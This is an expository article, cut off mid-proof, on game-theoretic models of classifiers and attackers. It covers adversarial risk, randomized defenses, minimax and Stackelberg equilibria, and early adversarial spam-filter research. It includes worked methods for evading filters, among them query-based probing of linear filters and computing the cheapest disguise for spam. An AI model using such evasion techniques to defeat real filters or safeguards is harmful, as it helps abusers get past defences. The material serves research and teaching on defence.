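# Classifiers and attackers as players in a game: who moves first, who randomizes and what follows

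## Players, payoffs and who moves first

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. An email filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, an image model identifies the object in a photograph, and a chatbot safeguard labels requests as harmful or harmless. Some people want the classifier to assign the wrong label, and they change their input until it does. For example, a spammer misspells words that would identify a message as spam, and an impostor wears a disguise to fool a camera system. Researchers call an input altered for this purpose an adversarial example.

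Ordinary machine learning assumes that future inputs will resemble the training data. That assumption fails once the inputs depend on the classifier, as when spammers change their messages in response to a change in the filter. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, deals with this kind of dependence. Researchers have applied it to classifiers since 2004, beginning with spam filters.

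Much of what they found depends on who moves first. A spammer who has to write a message before the filter exists is far worse off than one who can study the finished filter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) poses the question "Who goes first and is the game repeated?" and notes that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker goes first. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, that paper raised the issue of the order of play, which an earlier formulation of the problem as pure optimization had largely left out.

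### What each player can do

The *defender* chooses the classifier. The *attacker* changes inputs, either to make the classifier err or to gain a favorable decision. Some people with the second aim are not ordinarily called attackers. In strategic classification, the field of *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), the attacker may be a loan applicant who adjusts the features a lender looks at without changing their real ability to repay.

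Modeling the contest between a classifier and an attacker as a game requires specifying each player's possible actions and their payoffs for each outcome, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the research, recommends. The defender usually outputs a label, but in some versions of the game can also report a confidence value or refuse to classify an input that looks manipulated.

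The attacker's actions form the *perturbation set*, which contains the altered inputs that the attacker may submit in place of a given original. For images, researchers often use a ball of radius epsilon (ε), which contains every image within distance ε of the original. In many of the experiments that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined, ε was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. No pixel could change by more than about 3 percent of its range, so the altered image looks the same as the original to a person. A small ball is sometimes a poor model of the attacker's options. For example, someone who wears a mask to get past a camera can look like anybody, as long as nobody notices the mask.

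### Adversarial risk

The usual measure of a defense is its *adversarial risk*, the expected error when each input is replaced by the worst one in its perturbation set. For a single classifier $f$, with inputs $x$ and true labels $y$ from some population, and with $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for the perturbation set around $x$, it is

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

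The term in braces is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so an input counts as lost if even one point of its perturbation set fools the classifier. The formula also gives the order of moves. The classifier $f$ is fixed first, and then an attacker who knows $f$ maximizes over $x'$ separately for each input.

A *randomized classifier* draws its label, or the model that produces the label, at random for each query. Suppose the defender draws $f$ from a probability distribution $\mu$. The attacker knows $\mu$ but not the draw, so the best the attacker can do is to find the one altered input that is most likely to succeed:

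$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\Pr_{f\sim\mu}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

The calculation is the same when the defender randomizes the label directly. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), the loss on an input is the probability that the drawn label is wrong, and the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes this probability.

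If the attacker could see which classifier was drawn, the maximum would move inside the probability, and the risk would be the average of the individual classifiers' risks. That average cannot be lower than the smallest of those risks, so a randomized classifier can have lower risk than the best model in its mixture only if the attacker cannot see the draw.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example that can be checked by hand. Half of the data are negative examples at the point 0 on a line. The other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. There are two classifiers. The first labels a point positive only if it lies left of −1/2, and the second only if it lies right of +1/2. Each classifier mislabels a quarter of the data without an attacker and all of it with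 one, so its adversarial risk is 1.

Suppose the defender picks one of the two classifiers by a fair coin toss for each query. The attacker can still move every positive point to 0, where both classifiers output "negative", so those attacks always succeed. But the attacker must move a negative point either left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier, so those attacks succeed half the time. The risk falls to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

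### Best responses and equilibria

A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. Adversarial risk is the defender's error when the attacker plays a best response. A *pure strategy* is a single choice, such as a particular filter, and a *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over such choices.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Every other game is *general-sum*. Adversarial risk fits the zero-sum case because the attacker wants precisely the errors that the defender wants to avoid, but real attackers often want only certain errors. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* gives the example of an intruder at a secure building with face recognition. The intruder needs the system to mistake them for someone with permission to enter, while the defender wants it to identify every face correctly.

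The appropriate solution concept depends on what each player knows about the other's choice. When neither sees the other's choice, the standard one is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In the example on the line, the defender's fair coin toss is one of the two strategies in such an equilibrium. The other cannot be to push every negative point to the right, because the defender would then always use the left-hand classifier and cut the risk to 1/2. If the attacker also tosses a fair coin to decide whether each negative point goes left or right, the risk is 3/4 and neither player can improve on it alone.

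In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy first, and a follower responds after seeing it. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible strategy and picks the strategy that gives the leader the highest payoff, given that response. The leader's strategy and the follower's best response to it form a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

The follower may have several best responses that are equally good for the follower but not for the leader. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026), which studies how a group of drones can fence in a hijacked one, describes the two standard conventions for breaking such ties. Under the optimistic (or strong) rule, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Under the pessimistic (or weak) rule, the follower picks the tied response that is worst for the leader.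 In a zero-sum game the rule makes no difference, because responses that are equally good for one player are equally good for the other.

The same payoffs can be used in a simultaneous or a sequential game. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a surrogate, a stand-in for the model under attack, and the defender chooses which model to run. If the defender keeps that choice private, the paper treats the game as simultaneous and looks for a Nash equilibrium. If the defender discloses it, the game becomes a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) sorts earlier models into those where the players move simultaneously, those where the attacker moves first and those where the defender does.

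### Why moving second never hurts in a zero-sum game

Write $L(d,a)$ for the defender's loss, and so the attacker's gain, when the defender plays $d$ and the attacker plays $a$. A defender who commits first should expect the worst reply, and can hold the loss to $\min_d\max_a L(d,a)$. An attacker who commits first faces a defender who replies as well as possible, and can secure $\max_a\min_d L(d,a)$. The second number is never larger than the first. For any two strategies $d'$ and $a'$,

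$$\min_{d} L(d,a')\;\le\; L(d',a')\;\le\;\max_{a} L(d',a).$$

The left end does not depend on $d'$ and the right end does not depend on $a'$, so one may take the largest value on the left and the smallest on the right, which gives

$$\max_a\min_d L(d,a)\;\le\;\min_d\max_a L(d,a).$$

Both players do at least as well by going second as by going first, since the defender loses no more and the attacker gains no less. *Minimax theorems*, a set of 2025 lecture notes from the University of Michigan, describes this inequality as an advantage for whichever player goes second. The difference between the two sides of the inequality, called the *duality gap*, measures how much the order of moves matters.

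### Two filters and two evasions

The oldest illustration is matching pennies, a children's game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The same idea applies easily to spam. Suppose a spammer can either misspell the telltale words or hide the text in a picture. The defender has one filter that catches misspellings but misses text in pictures, and another that does the reverse, and can run only one on each message. The table gives the probability that the spam gets through.

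| | Misspelled words | Text in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling filter | 0 | 1 |
| Picture filter | 1 | 0 |

If the defender moves first with a pure strategy, the spammer sees which filter is running and uses the other trick, so the value is 1. If the spammer moves first, the defender installs the matching filter and the value is 0. The duality gap is therefore 1, the largest possible. The game also has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell of the table one player would rather switch.

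If the first player can randomize, the second gains nothing from knowing the first's plan. If the defender leads and runs the spelling filter with probability $p$, misspelled spam gets through with probability $1-p$ and picture spam with probability $p$. The spammer, knowing $p$, picks the type more likely to get through, so the defender does best with $p=1/2$, which lets half the spam through. If the spammer leads instead and misspells with probability $q$, the spelling filter lets through $1-q$ of the spam and the picture filter lets through $q$. The defender picks the filter that lets less through, so the spammer does best with $q=1/2$, and half the spam again gets through.

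John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. If $p$ and $q$ now stand for the two players' mixed strategies, and $L(p,q)$ for the expected loss, his *minimax theorem* states that

$$\max_{q}\min_{p}L(p,q)\;=\;\min_{p}\max_{q}L(p,q).$$

The common number is the *value* of the game.

The inequality above is half of the proof. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* proves the other half geometrically. If λ is any number below what the defender loses by leading, every mixture of filters leaves some evasion that earns the attacker more than λ. Each mixture defines a point whose coordinates are the attacker's payoffs from each evasion, minus λ. These points, together with all points at least as large in every coordinate, form a closed convex set (one without dents or holes). The origin lies outside this set, because a mixture that put it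 inside would hold every evasion to λ or less. A plane therefore separates the set from the origin. The plane's coefficients cannot be negative, and once rescaled to add up to 1, they give the attacker probabilities that earn more than λ against every filter. Since λ can be arbitrarily close to the defender's loss from leading, the two sides of the equation must be equal.

Fair coins are optimal here only because the two tricks are worth the same to the spammer. Suppose a picture message that gets through does twice the damage, so the 1 in the upper right cell becomes a 2. The defender should now run the picture filter two thirds of the time, which leaves the spammer indifferent between the tricks. Misspelled spam gets through with probability 2/3 and does 1 unit of damage, while picture spam gets through with probability 1/3 and does 2, so the expected loss is 2/3 either way. (*Game Theory,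 Alive* solves a betting game with the same numbers.) Less obviously, the spammer's optimal mixture uses misspelling, the less damaging trick, two thirds of the time, because the defender is guarding harder against picture spam.

Von Neumann's theorem assumes finitely many pure strategies, but a neural network has infinitely many possible parameter settings. Extending the result to neural networks would therefore require a separate proof.

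### When leading pays

In a general-sum game, going first can be an advantage. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a small abstract game, which can be read as one between a defender who chooses whether to inspect messages and a sender who chooses whether to cheat. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the sender's.

| | Sender cheats | Sender behaves |
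|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Inspection | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Inspecting lowers the defender's payoff by 1 whatever the sender does. If both choose at the same time, the defender will not inspect, the sender anticipates this and cheats, and the defender gets 1. A defender who can commit to inspecting gets 2, because the sender then prefers to behave. Announcing an inspection without commitment would achieve nothing, because the sender knows that the defender would prefer to skip it once the sender had decided to behave.

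The defender does better still by committing to a mixture. If it inspects 51 percent of the time, the sender still prefers to behave, and the defender gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of inspection falls towards one half, the defender's payoff rises towards 2.5. At exactly one half the sender is indifferent, so the outcome depends on the rule for ties. Under the optimistic rule the sender behaves and the defender gets 2.5. Under the pessimistic rule the sender cheats and the defender gets 0.5, so there is no best commitment, because the defender can improve on any probability above one half by moving closer to one half. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, prove that the same thing can happen in a game between a defender who places sensors on a network and an intruder who picks routes through it.

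This is consistent with the inequality for zero-sum games, where the follower wants only to hurt the leader and information can only help them do it. Here the sender has interests of their own, and the defender's commitment changes which action serves those interests. A leader who commits to the best available mixture never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that ties are broken in the leader's favor. This is because the leader could always commit to their equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to it. In a zero-sum game, the leader's payoff from the best commitment equals their equilibrium payoff, by von Neumann's theorem.

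These results require the follower to see the leader's mixture but not the action drawn from it. An inspector who tosses the coin in public gets 2 on inspection days and 1 on the others, which is worse than inspecting every day. Lin and colleagues make the same point with two routes, two targets and one perfect sensor. An intruder who can see the sensor takes the other route, and the defender gets −1. If the defender places the sensor by a hidden coin toss, the intruder does best to attack along both routes. One of the attacks fails, and the defender gets 0.

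In at least one setting, secrecy works against the defender. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* compares two versions of a game in which the defender meets one applicant after another. In one version, the applicant knows only the distribution from which the defender draws a classifier; in the other, the applicant sees the classifier itself before responding. *Regret* measures how much worse the defender did over many rounds than the best single strategy would have done in hindsight. Regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds when the draw is hidden, but the defender can keep the average regret per round shrinking towards zero when the draw is revealed. This problem differs from Conitzer's because the defender has to learn a good rule along the way, whereas Conitzer's leader knows all the payoffs at the outset.

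### Four moments

"Who moves first?" can have more than one answer, because an encounter between a classifier and an attacker has at least four points at which somebody makes a decision. The table assumes a *white-box attacker*, who knows everything about the defense except the results of its random draws. The attacker knows only the distribution of those results, unless a value leaks.

| Moment | What the defender knows | What the attacker knows |
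|---|---|---|
| The defender fixes the design | The training data and a guess at the perturbation set | Nothing yet about this design |
| The system draws any random or secret values | The values, if the system keeps them | The design, and the distribution of the values |
| The attacker chooses the input | The design and any values already drawn, but not the input | The original input, its true label, the design, and any drawn values that have leaked |
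| The system gives its output | The submitted input, but neither the original nor the true label | The output, if the system shows it |

The second and third moments can come in either order. A system may draw a secret key once, when it goes into service, or draw fresh randomness for each query after the input arrives. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defense, but only the distribution of the randomness used at test time. Under this assumption, the timing of the draw doesn't matter for a single query. It does matter over many queries, because a fixed value affects every output and an attacker can combine information about it from those outputs.

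In game theory, moves are simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. A filter built in January and a spam message written in June are simultaneous moves if the spammer knows nothing about the filter and its designer could not foresee the message. Knowledge can also reverse the order of moves. A defender who collects last month's attacks and trains a detector on them moves second, and does well as long as the attacks don't change. But if the attacker generates each new example from the current model's parameters, the attacker moves second. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that the defender then has no fixed distribution of attacks to detect.

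The defender has a real second move only if the defense depends on something that arises after the input is submitted and that the attacker could not have computed beforehand, such as a fresh random draw or a decision that nobody had yet made. The last row of the table is the most likely to mislead on this point, because a classifier always produces its output after the input arrives, and some defenses also clean up the input or adjust the model before they answer. If the defender fixed the whole procedure at the design stage and the attacker knows it, the attacker can run it in advance on every candidate input and submit one that still fools the classifier.

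## 2004–2010: Spam filtering becomes a game

In the early 2000s the standard spam filter used naive Bayes, a method that scores an email by adding up the evidence from its individual words. It worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers then rebuilt the filters by hand, and the spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) proposed a method that computes the spammer's best evasion of the current filter in advance and then builds the best filter against that evasion.

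### What each side gains and pays

A message has features $x$ and a true class $y$, which is + for spam and − for legitimate mail. The defender chooses a classifier $C$. The spammer chooses a rule $A$ that turns each spam message $x$ into an altered message $A(x)$, and cannot touch legitimate mail. The two players maximize

$$U_D=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\big[u_D(C(A(x)),y)-V(x)\big],$$

$$U_A=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\big[u_A(C(A(x)),y)-W(x,A(x))\big].$$

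Here $u_D$ and $u_A$ are the players' payoffs when a message of class $y$ receives the label $C(A(x))$. $V$ is the defender's cost of measuring the features the filter uses, which is close to zero for email. $W$ is the spammer's cost of altering the message, such as lost sales from a garbled advertisement. The model has no fixed perturbation set, so the spammer may alter a message in any way, but will not choose an alteration that costs more than it earns.

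The game is general-sum. The defender's worst error is to block a legitimate message, and the spammer gains nothing from that.

Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows all the payoffs and costs, and that the spammer also knows the trained filter. They admit that this is unlikely in practice, but they think each side could make a rough guess. The defender first trains a naive Bayes filter on untampered mail, as if spammers never adapted. The spammer then computes the best way to evade that filter, assuming that the defender doesn't expect evasion. Finally, the defender anticipates this evasion and computes the best response to it.

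*A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) lists this among the simultaneous games. The label fits only loosely, because the spammer responds to a filter that the defender has already replaced.

### The cheapest camouflage

Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so the log-odds that a message is spam are a sum:

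$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

The filter blocks the message if this score exceeds a threshold set by the defender's payoffs. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a correct decision, −1 for missing a spam message and −10 for blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is then the better choice only if the odds of spam are above 5.5 to 1. If the payoff for blocking a legitimate message is −1,000, the odds must be above about 500 to 1.

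The *gap* is the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold. To get through, the spammer has to lower the score by at least the gap. Let $g_{i,v}$ be the reduction from changing feature $i$ to value $v$, let $c_{i,v}$ be its cost, and let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 if not. The cheapest camouflage solves an integer program:

$$\min\sum_{i,v}c_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,v}g_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v}\ge\text{gap},\qquad\sum_v\delta_{i,v}\le 1\ \text{for each } i.$$

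This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag with the best combination of items. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case efficiently. But if the spammer rounds the scores to whole numbers, dynamic programming solves the rounded problem by building up from smaller ones. Let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the score by $w$ using only the first $i$ features. When each feature has one possible change, with gain $g_i$ and cost $c_i$,

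$$F(i,w)=\min\{F(i-1,w),\;F(i-1,w-g_i)+c_i\},$$

where $F$ is 0 once no reduction is needed. The spammer either leaves feature $i$ alone or changes it and has less left to do.

In this example, an email has a gap of 3 and three possible changes, with (gain, cost) pairs of (1, 1), (2, 1.5) and (3, 3). Each row of the table makes one more change available and shows the lowest cost of each reduction.

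| Changes available | Reduce by 1 | Reduce by 2 | Reduce by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | impossible | impossible |
| and (2, 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| and (3, 3) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The last change alone would close the gap at a cost of 3, but the other two together would close it for 2.5. A spammer who earns 20 from a delivered message makes those two changes, while one who earns only 2 sends the email unchanged and the filter blocks it.

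### The defender's reply

The spammer's rule changes only one of the probabilities the defender needs, namely how likely each message is among spam. The new value adds up all the originals that the spammer would have turned into the message received:

$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid +).$$

The defender puts this into Bayes' rule in place of the old value. Listing every possible original would take too long, but Dalvi and colleagues prove that if $x'$ is the cheapest camouflage of some spam message, it is also the cheapest camouflage of any message partway between the two. In the example, an email that already contains the first change has a gap of 2, and the cheapest way to get it delivered is to make the second change, which produces the same $x'$. The defender can therefore start the search from messages that differ from $x'$ in a single feature. Counting only those messages worked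 well in the experiments.

The formula assigns probability zero to the undisguised form of any spam message that the old filter would block and the spammer could profitably disguise, because no rational spammer would send it that way. The new filter therefore lets the undisguised message through. This helps legitimate messages that look like crude spam, but a spammer who foresaw this change could stop disguising messages.

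### Results on real email

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam. The simulated spammer earned 20 for each delivered message and was tested in three scenarios. In the first, it lost 1 for each word it added, so up to 20 words were worth adding. In the second, it lost 0.1 for each character it added, which raised the limit to 200 characters. In the third, it could replace words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and lost 1 for each replacement. The defender had the payoffs described above, with a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message.

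The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam got through with a penalty of 10. The number of blocked legitimate messages is in parentheses.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 (2) | |
| Added words | 481 (2) | 93 (0) |
| Added characters | 477 (2) | 94 (0) |
| Synonyms | 408 (2) | 164 (1) |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, naive Bayes, but the new filter undid the damage. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. With a penalty of 1,000, 414 spam messages altered this way got past naive Bayes and 229 got past the new filter.

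These figures measure the benefit of forecasting the attacker correctly. The simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy that the defender had computed, with costs that the defender knew. When Dalvi and colleagues ran more rounds of the added-words scenario, play never settled, and the defender's payoff alternated between two values. Words that spammers used heavily in one round stopped making a message look legitimate, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful again.

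### Why they did not look for an equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem for the special case where, for any two given messages, the spammer either can change the first into the second at a cost of 1 or cannot make the change. In this case, a Nash equilibrium always exists, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages.

They had several reasons for not pursuing equilibria more generally. Even the algorithm for the special case needs the exact probability of every message, which neither player has. With $n$ yes-or-no features, there are also $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ ways to label them, so five features allow more than four billion classifiers. The best general algorithms known at the time could take time exponential in the number of strategies. Finally, equilibrium theory assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered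 highly unrealistic for spammers, and it doesn't specify how to play against an opponent who doesn't.

### Learning the filter by testing it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to a different assumption, that spammers know the filter. Spammers rarely do, but they can experiment, for example by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek asked how many such queries a spammer needs.

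Their spammer has an ideal message $x^a$ and incurs a penalty of $\sum_i a_i|x_i-x_i^a|$ for departing from it. Given one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, the spammer tries to find a passing message whose penalty is within a given factor of the minimum. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding such a message can be much easier than reconstructing the whole filter.

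They solved the problem for linear filters, which block a message when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes is one of these. If the features can take any numerical value, the spammer proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the passing one. At some point the label flips, which identifies a feature with nonzero weight.
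2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary between blocked and passed.
3. From there, vary each other feature until the label changes. The distance needed gives the size of its weight $w_i$ relative to the first feature's.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the largest $|w_i|/a_i$, which lowers the score most per unit of cost.

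The resulting cost is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum, for any $\varepsilon>0$ the spammer chooses.

Features that record only whether a word is present are harder to probe because they have no intermediate values to try. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. But if all changes count equally, the spammer can still find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the original spam. The spammer starts from the passing message and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. If some passing message needed fewer than half as many changes as the result, at least one of its changes would lower the spam score at least as much as the two weakest current changes together, so the search would not have stopped.

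Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages labeled by their recipients. The simulated spammer knew only a list of English words. With a list of 23,000 words, the median successful attack on naive Bayes changed 23 words after 261,000 queries. With 1,000 random words, the median attack on the maximum entropy filter changed 12 words after 9,000 queries. No successful attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. The spammer failed to find a starting feature in 16.3 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 percent against maximum entropy, though a different pair of starting messages would probably have helped.

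So a spammer can gain the advantage of moving second without being told anything about the filter. This takes thousands of test messages, and the filter has to stay the same while the spammer sends them. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns is still useful after the defender retrains.

### Letting the attacker lead

Retraining is the starting point for Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. They criticized the 2004 model because its spammer targets the original filter and ignores the reply. In their own model the attacker leads, choosing a transformation $T$ of the bad items. The defender observes the result and tunes the best classifier $h_T$ against it. The attacker foresees this and chooses

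$$T^e=\arg\max_T\int_{L(h_T)}g(T,x)\,f_b^T(x)\,dx,$$

where $f_b^T$ is the distribution of bad items after the transformation, $L(h_T)$ is the region that the classifier accepts, and $g$ is the attacker's profit from an accepted item. The pair $(T^e,h_{T^e})$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, compare three features, each used alone, to predict which would remain useful once attackers had adapted. Good and bad items are equally common. For both, the feature's values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the average for good items is 1. An undisguised bad item earns the attacker a profit of 1, and the penalty is the profit the attacker loses for each unit of change to the item.

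| Average of bad items | Penalty | Error before the attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The feature that best separates the classes at the start ends up the worst, because attackers can change it without penalty. The feature that carries the highest penalty for changes isn't the best either, because it separated the classes poorly from the start.

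Another of their examples shows what it means for the attacker to move first. Of every 100 messages, 80 are spam. A telltale mark, such as a blacklisted address, appears in 80 percent of the spam and 10 percent of the legitimate mail. Blocking a legitimate message is three times as bad for the defender as passing a spam message, which counts as a loss of 1. At equilibrium the spammer removes the mark from 19/32 of the marked spam, or about 59 percent, and lets the filter catch the rest. This leaves 54 spam messages and 18 legitimate ones unmarked. The defender loses 54 by passing all the unmarked mail and 18 × 3 = 54 by blocking it. If the spammer removed the mark from slightly more spam, the defender would do better to block everything.

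Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues present such an outcome as stable, but in this example it is stable only if the defender reacts at once. If the filter kept accepting unmarked mail, the spammer would remove every mark, raising the average profit per spam message from about 1.19 to 1.40 under the paper's profit function. The spammer holds back only because the defender would retrain the filter before the extra profit made the change worthwhile.

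The model also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, and that the defender retunes one type of classifier and never switches to another. Liu and Chawla also let the attacker move first, but their max-min model requires only the attacker's payoff function, according to Zhou and colleagues. In a zero-sum game, however, the max-min value may understate the defender's loss to an attacker who sees the finished filter.

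Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, rejected the order in which the attacker moves first and had the filter move first instead. When the attacker moves first, the defender learns how future data will differ before committing and faces an ordinary optimization problem, which they considered contrary to the whole idea of an adversary. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, stress that the defender chooses the features and the type of classifier before the attacker moves. A defender who dislikes the predicted outcome can change those choices or make a feature harder to fake, as when a lender starts checking whether applicants own their homes. But the defender still tunes the filter last in this model, whereas a spammer with a test account can probe the tuned filter and move again.

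## 2009–2012: Simultaneous play compared with a filter that commits first

Brückner and Scheffer studied two alternatives to the attacker-first game. In their 2009 paper, the defender and the attacker choose at the same time. In their 2011 paper, the defender commits to a filter and the attacker replies. The players have the same kinds of cost functions in both games, so comparing the two can show how the order of moves affects the outcome. Christian Kanzow found a mistake in the 2009 paper and worked with them to correct it. Brückner's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, covers both games and also the attacker-first order, where the defender sees the new emails, without their labels, before training the filter.

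### What each player pays

The filter gives a message with features $x$ the score $w^\top x$ and blocks it if the score is positive. The defender chooses the weights $w$. The attacker is a single "sender" who stands for everyone who writes email, honest or not. This sender turns the $n$ training messages $x_i$ into altered messages $\tilde x_i$, which serve as a forecast of future mail. Both players minimize a cost:

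$$J_D(w,\tilde x)=\sum_i c_{D,i}\,\ell_D(w^\top\tilde x_i,y_i)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

$$J_A(w,\tilde x)=\sum_i c_{A,i}\,\ell_A(w^\top\tilde x_i,y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

The losses $\ell_D$ and $\ell_A$ measure how bad the filter's score for a message is for the defender and the sender, and the factors $c$ weight each message by its importance to each player. The defender's objective also penalizes large weights, a standard precaution against overfitting. The sender's objective penalizes altering messages, and a larger $\rho_A$ increases this penalty.

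Earlier worst-case classifiers were designed on the assumption that the sender wants to harm the defender as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer considered this too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of the defender's goal of filtering spam well. Both players even want honest mail to be delivered.

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They assumed that the email provider pays to store each message it doesn't identify as spam, in proportion to the message's size, while all spam messages matter equally to the spammer. The filter from the simultaneous game used less storage than the other filters at almost any given rate of delivering legitimate mail. The worst-case filters could not account for the provider and the spammer weighting messages differently.

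### One message, two orders of play

A game with one spam message and one feature, initially equal to 1, can be solved by hand. Let the defender's cost be $-w\tilde x+w^2/2$ and the sender's $w\tilde x+(\tilde x-1)^2/2$. The defender wants the score $w\tilde x$ to be high and the sender wants it to be low, but each player's cost also includes a penalty that doesn't appear in the other's. If the sender knows $w$, its best reply is $\tilde x=1-w$.

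A defender who ignores the sender assumes $\tilde x=1$ and chooses $w=1$, and the sender then removes the feature entirely. In simultaneous play, the defender's best response to $\tilde x$ is $w=\tilde x$, and the only equilibrium has both equal to 1/2. A defender who commits first can substitute the sender's reply into the defender's cost, which becomes $-w(1-w)+w^2/2$ and is lowest at $w=1/3$.

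| Defender | Weight | Altered feature | Defender's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the sender | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Plays simultaneously | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| Commits first | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/6 | 5/18 |

The sender alters the message more when the weight is larger, so a defender who commits first has a reason to choose a smaller weight. A defender who moves simultaneously takes the altered message as fixed and has no such reason. Both players are better off when the defender commits first, which could not happen in a zero-sum game.

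Commitment helps the defender only if the sender responds to it. If the sender cannot see the filter and has already settled on $\tilde x=1/2$, a weight of 1/3 gives the defender a loss of −1/9, slightly worse than the −1/8 from playing 1/2.

### When simultaneous play has exactly one equilibrium

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, proved that the simultaneous game has at least one Nash equilibrium if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties are strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. For the equilibrium to be unique, they added three conditions:

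- The two losses have the same second derivative at every score.
- The penalties are large enough. With the penalties above, this means $\rho_D\rho_A>n\tau^2\sum_i c_{D,i}c_{A,i}$, where $\tau$ is the largest possible value of $\tfrac12|\ell_D'+\ell_A'|$, half the sum of the losses' slopes.
- Either each message matters equally to both players, or the cost of altering one message doesn't depend on the changes to the others.

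The proof combines the players' gradients into one vector $g$, which contains the slope of $J_D$ in the defender's own choice and the slope of $J_A$ in the sender's. (If the players' cost factors differ, the sender's entries also need rescaling.) At an equilibrium $a$, neither player can lower their cost by moving towards any other allowed point $b$, so $g(a)^\top(b-a)\ge 0$. If $b$ were a second equilibrium, then $g(b)^\top(a-b)\ge 0$ as well. Adding the two inequalities gives

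$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^\top(a-b)\le 0.$$

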